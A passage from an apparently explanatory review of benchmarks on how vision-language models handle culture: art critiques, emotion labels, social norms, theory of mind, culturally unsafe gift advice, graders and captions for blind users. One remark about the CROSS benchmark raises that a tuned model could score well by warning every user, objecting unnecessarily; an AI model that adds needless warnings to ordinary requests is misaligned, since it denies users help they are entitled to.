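5. aesthetics: the painting expresses principles such as "spirit resonance".

The critics were specialists with at least ten years' experience. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.80 for the first two layers and somewhat lower, at 0.72, for the three deeper ones. These figures measure agreement on which points a critique covers, so two experts could agree that a critique discusses symbolism and still disagree about what a symbol means.

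Yu and colleagues then had five models write critiques of 336 works, and a program searched the critiques for keywords linked to 25 to 30 points per tradition. The table gives the share of points covered.

| Model | Layers 1–2 | Layers 3–5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.2% | 58.1% |
| GPT-4o | 87.1% | 46.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 85.6% | 54.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.3% | 48.2% |
| GLM-4V-Flash | 78.4% | 40.7% |

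Every model's coverage falls by 31 to 40 points in the upper layers. But the experts' own critiques cover only 70% to 89% of those layers, compared with at least 93% of the lower two, so 100% is the wrong standard for a model. Keyword matching adds error too. It correlated at 0.82 with human counts on 50 critiques, and experts judged 78% of its matches correct. It can miss an idea expressed in other words, and it credits a term like "spirit resonance" even if the critique never identifies where the painting shows it. Yu and colleagues found that models often used terms this way, and they present the scores as a diagnostic check, not a ranking.

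Emotional responses vary much more. *ArtECulture* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2026) combined existing and new annotations of 6,792 artworks by speakers of English, Chinese and Arabic, who each chose one of nine emotion labels for a work. The most common label was the same in all three language communities for only 13.6% of the works.

People within a community also disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure like kappa that allows for many annotators, was only 0.31 to 0.32. On average, the most popular emotion received 71% of the votes in English, 76% in Chinese and 70% in Arabic. Even these figures overstate agreement, because Chen and colleagues discarded works without a majority, including a third of those they had newly collected.

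Gemini 3.5 Flash, the best of 16 models, predicted 49.9% of the labels correctly. A typical annotator agreed with their own community's label about 72% of the time, so 72% is a fairer target than 100%. Every model did best on English (50% to 59%), and nearly all did worst on Arabic (28% to 42%). Disagreement among annotators can't explain this gap, since English and Arabic speakers agreed with their own communities about equally often.

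The "Arabic" label is a limited proxy for a culture, because about 74% of the Arabic speakers who annotated the new works lived in Egypt.

### Norms, intentions and advice

The two images in a *NormViz* pair differ in one culturally relevant detail. In a Japanese example, a guest gives a plate decorated with four koi in one image and three in the other. Four is unlucky in Japan because the word for it sounds like the word for death. The model labels each image as culturally significant, inappropriate or neutral, and gets credit for a pair only if both labels are right. Random guessing would get about 11% of pairs right (1/3 × 1/3).

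The best of 21 models, Gemini 3 Flash, succeeded on 25.3%, followed by Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 23.0%, GPT-5.2 on 22.7% and LLaVA-OneVision-7B on 19.8%. Qwen2.5-VL was nevertheless poor at spotting offence, with an F1 score of 13.8 for inappropriate behaviour compared with 58.7 for culturally significant behaviour. Neither image is offensive in 64% of pairs, so a model can rank near the top without being able to recognise inappropriate behaviour.

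Tuning on 64,000 synthetic images with explanations raised Qwen3-VL-4B's pair score from 14.9% to 27.7% and its F1 for inappropriate behaviour from 12.1 to 29.8. The training examples used the same question as the test, so some of the gain may come from practice with the format.

Understanding a social scene also involves inferring what people believe, feel and intend, which psychologists call theory of mind. The cross-cultural theory-of-mind benchmark has 5,095 multiple-choice questions about 394 pictures. GPT-4.1 drafted the questions and two trained annotators checked them. People answered 98.3% of a sample correctly. Of the ten models tested, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 93.9%, LLaVA-NeXT 71.3% and LLaVA-1.5 43.3%.

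Qwen2.5-VL's near-human result depended little on the pictures. The model scored between 90% and 95% on the three parts of the test without them, and at most 2.5 points higher with them. *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* attributes this to a preference for positive answers. To avoid stereotypes, the annotators had removed questions that showed people in an undignified way, so the kindest option was often correct and the answers were easier to guess.

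A more direct test of harm is whether a model gives bad advice. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Cultural Safety*, wrote requests that seem harmless without the attached image. In one, a user wants a housewarming gift for a colleague in Iran who likes glass items, and asks where to buy the ones in the picture. The picture shows wine glasses, and alcohol is illegal in Iran. Their CROSS benchmark has 1,284 such requests covering 16 countries and 14 languages.

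GPT-4o graded each answer on four criteria: whether the model recognised the norm (awareness), whether its advice respected the norm (compliance), whether it explained the norm, and whether it was helpful. The table gives results for English requests in the larger part of the benchmark.

| Model | Awareness | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Pangea-7B | 7.7% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 9.1% | 28.4% |
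| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 17.6% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o | 20.3% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.7% | 46.5% |

Pangea's training on cultural data evidently didn't prepare it for these requests. Its awareness was even lower in local languages, at 4.4%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's compliance score is misleadingly high, because Qiu and colleagues found that the model often failed to recognise the object and so never recommended it.

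Tuning on culturally grounded answers raised GPT-4o's awareness from 20% to 80% and its compliance from 26% to 81%. However, every request in CROSS contains a hidden violation of local customs, so a model that warned every user could also score well. Testing the tuned model on requests involving acceptable gifts would show how often it objects unnecessarily.

### Automated graders

People's judgements are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers often use a model to grade answers instead. In CROSS, for example, GPT-4o graded its own answers. Researchers have to check for each task whether the grader agrees with people.

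Mukherjee and Ghosh (2025), in *Toward Socially Aware Vision-Language Models*, found a mismatch between automated measures and human ratings. Five open models wrote 73,500 children's stories, each based on an image and a child's nationality, covering 42 countries. One automated measure was how often CLIP's similarity scores matched images with the right stories for the same nationality. Human raters scored 50 stories per model on ten qualities, such as authenticity and avoidance of stereotypes.

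| Model | CLIP matching | Average rating out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM2 2.2B | 28.7% | 4.05 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 27.6% | 4.85 |
| InternVL3-8B | 27.6% | 5.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 22.2% | 6.81 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 21.6% | 6.37 |

One ranking is almost the exact reverse of the other. Mukherjee and Ghosh suspect that CLIP favours SmolVLM2's type of architecture. Story length may be a simpler explanation, because SmolVLM2's stories were the shortest and the original CLIP accepts only 77 tokens. It would process most of a short story but only the opening of a long one.

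The ratings average the scores of two people and Claude Sonnet 4, so they aren't purely human either. The two people were chosen for their knowledge of several cultures, but they can't have had an insider's view of all 42 countries.

In *ArtECulture*, Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-4.5V graded how well models explained the emotions they predicted. Their rankings of the 16 models correlated at 0.86 to 0.91. Chen and colleagues take this to confirm that the grading is reliable, but two graders can agree because they share the same preferences. They also had native speakers compare explanations from versions of one model, Qwen3.6-27B, for 100 images, which is better evidence.

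After tuning on the benchmark's training data, the open models predicted 66% to 69% of emotions correctly, but their explanations, which the accuracy score doesn't measure, became generic and shrank from about 31 words to 15. Both graders gave the tuned models' explanations lower scores. People agreed, preferring the untuned Qwen's explanations in 59% of English comparisons, 76% of Chinese and 68% of Arabic.

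The evidence is weaker for small differences. When Chen and colleagues gave Qwen retrieved notes on what objects mean in each culture, both graders' scores rose slightly. People preferred the new explanations in Chinese (42% to 26%, with the rest ties) and Arabic (38% to 31%), but not in English (16% to 19%).

### Image descriptions for blind people

Blind people already use VLMs to find out what is in front of them. In *Vision-Language Models under Cultural and Inclusive Considerations*, Karamolegkou, Rust and colleagues (2024) surveyed people with visual impairments about cultural information in captions and then built a test from VizWiz, a collection of photographs taken by blind people. They hired 165 annotators to look for pictures related to their own cultures, who found 324 images from 60 cultures. People had written the existing captions, and more than 96% of the annotators suggested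 adding cultural detail to them, so sighted helpers leave out such details too.

Sixty participants then judged captions for 100 of the images. They rated captions from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro as accurate more than 90% of the time, while two older models, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, were wrong more than half the time. Participants still preferred culture-specific captions written by people to those from any model.

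Automated scores and human judgements disagreed again when the models were asked for cultural detail. The cultural prompt lowered GPT-4o's score on CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption's wording matches reference captions, from 99.8 to 72.8, even when the references included cultural detail. But for four of the six models, people preferred the captions written with that prompt.

The strongest models still confused Bahraini, Jordanian and Egyptian banknotes, which could cost a blind shopper money. They also failed to recognise the Chinese leader Sun Yat-sen. Omissions may be more common than errors. *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (2025) reports that about a third of the captions inspected from Qwen2-VL and Idefics3 were accurate but generic, leaving out details such as the name of a symbol or the presence of a non-English script.

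These tests used real users' photographs but did not study how people use the systems. The participants who judged accuracy were presumably sighted, since they had to see the pictures. Karamolegkou and colleagues cite a 2024 diary study by Gonzalez and colleagues, in which blind and low-vision people used an AI scene-description app. The study found that such apps needed significant improvement before people would find them satisfying and trustworthy, but this finding concerned the general experience of using them, not cultural content.

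### Two kinds of harm

A system causes a harm of representation when it portrays a group badly, for example by misnaming its customs, leaving them out or stereotyping its people. It causes a harm of service when it is less useful to that group, and one mistake can cause both harms.

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Symbols, Missing Cultures*, studied such a case with 77 pictures of fires: 30 of Western festivals, 37 of non-Western traditions, and 10 of emergencies such as wildfires. They asked nine models to name the "cultural event or tradition" in each picture. As a stress test, they deliberately chose wording that could lead a model to label a wildfire as a festival.

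Eight of the nine models recognised Burning Man in at least 80% of its pictures. None recognised Huobajie, the torch festival of China's Yi people, and none scored above 15% on the Iranian festival of Sadeh. But the top score for Samhuinn, a Scottish fire festival, was only 10%, so a festival's fame seems to matter more than whether it is Western.

Qwen2.5-VL-72B recognised seven of the ten emergencies, and the other models recognised eight to ten. The wrong answers included Guy Fawkes Night and the Spanish festival of Las Fallas. Mistaking a wildfire for Guy Fawkes Night could delay a call for help. Describing Huobajie as a "bonfire festival" is a less dangerous error, but it omits what is distinctive about the festival.

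The study shows that the mistake can happen, but it used too few emergencies and too leading a prompt to show how often it would happen in practice. Its details also need some caution, because GPT-4o correctly names Huobajie in one example but scores 0% on that festival in the results.

The table sets out what kind of evidence there is for each harm.

| Harm | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Misnaming | A wildfire labelled as a festival | Laboratory tests |
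| Erasure | A caption that omits a symbol's name | Laboratory tests, some on blind people's photographs |
| Stereotyping | Stories that give Indian children only majority-group names | Laboratory tests |
| Bad advice | Wine glasses as a gift in Iran | Laboratory tests |
| Poorer accessibility | Confused banknotes | Laboratory tests on blind people's photographs; a diary study of app use in general |
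| Poorer search | Few correct matches for Telugu captions | Indirect, from laboratory tests of encoders |
| Poorer moderation | Offensive gestures that go unnoticed | Indirect, from laboratory tests of norms |

The evidence of harm is weakest in the last two rows. The Google encoders that matched Telugu captions poorly are the kind of model that can power image search, and a moderation system built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B might miss much of what people in a given country find offensive. None of these studies followed a deployed search engine or moderation system, so they don't show how often such failures reach users.

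Evidence from text-only models relates more closely to decisions about people. Bhandari describes an experiment in which language models scored real interview transcripts from Indian job seekers lower than those from British job seekers. Changing the names in the transcripts made no difference, so the lower scores seem to be due to style, such as sentence complexity.

### Who is harmed

Papers on cultural bias often don't make clear who the bias harms. Bhandari reviewed 20 of them and found that 60% identified the people directly affected vaguely or not at all, only 35% gave specific examples of how the bias could do harm, and 80% explained only vaguely how harm would affect people's use of the technology. The review was a small course project, so the percentages are rough, and most of the papers were about text.

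The criticism applies to several of the studies described here. *ArtECulture* measures whether a model can predict how Arabic speakers feel about a painting, but it isn't obvious who is worse off when the model can't. The work on image descriptions has a clearer purpose because it began with a group of users and a task they need help with.

There is still a good case for using laboratory benchmarks as an early warning, because they cost little to run, can cover countries where a product hasn't launched, and can reveal problems before anyone is harmed. Usage data can also miss the people a system serves worst, since they may stop using it. *Seeing Symbols, Missing Cultures* argues for more cultural testing before models are used in public-facing or safety-critical settings. A model that labels a wildfire as a festival even once in ten tries deserves a closer look.

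However, a score is useful as a warning only if it reflects the harm. Someone relying on the theory-of-mind benchmark would conclude that Qwen2.5-VL-7B understands social scenes almost as well as people do, but CROSS found it aware of the relevant norm in fewer than one request in ten. Bhandari recommends that papers on bias state who will be affected and how, and that researchers involve those communities. For image descriptions, researchers could do this by asking blind people in Bahrain and Egypt to use an app for a few weeks and recording which mistakes cause them harm.
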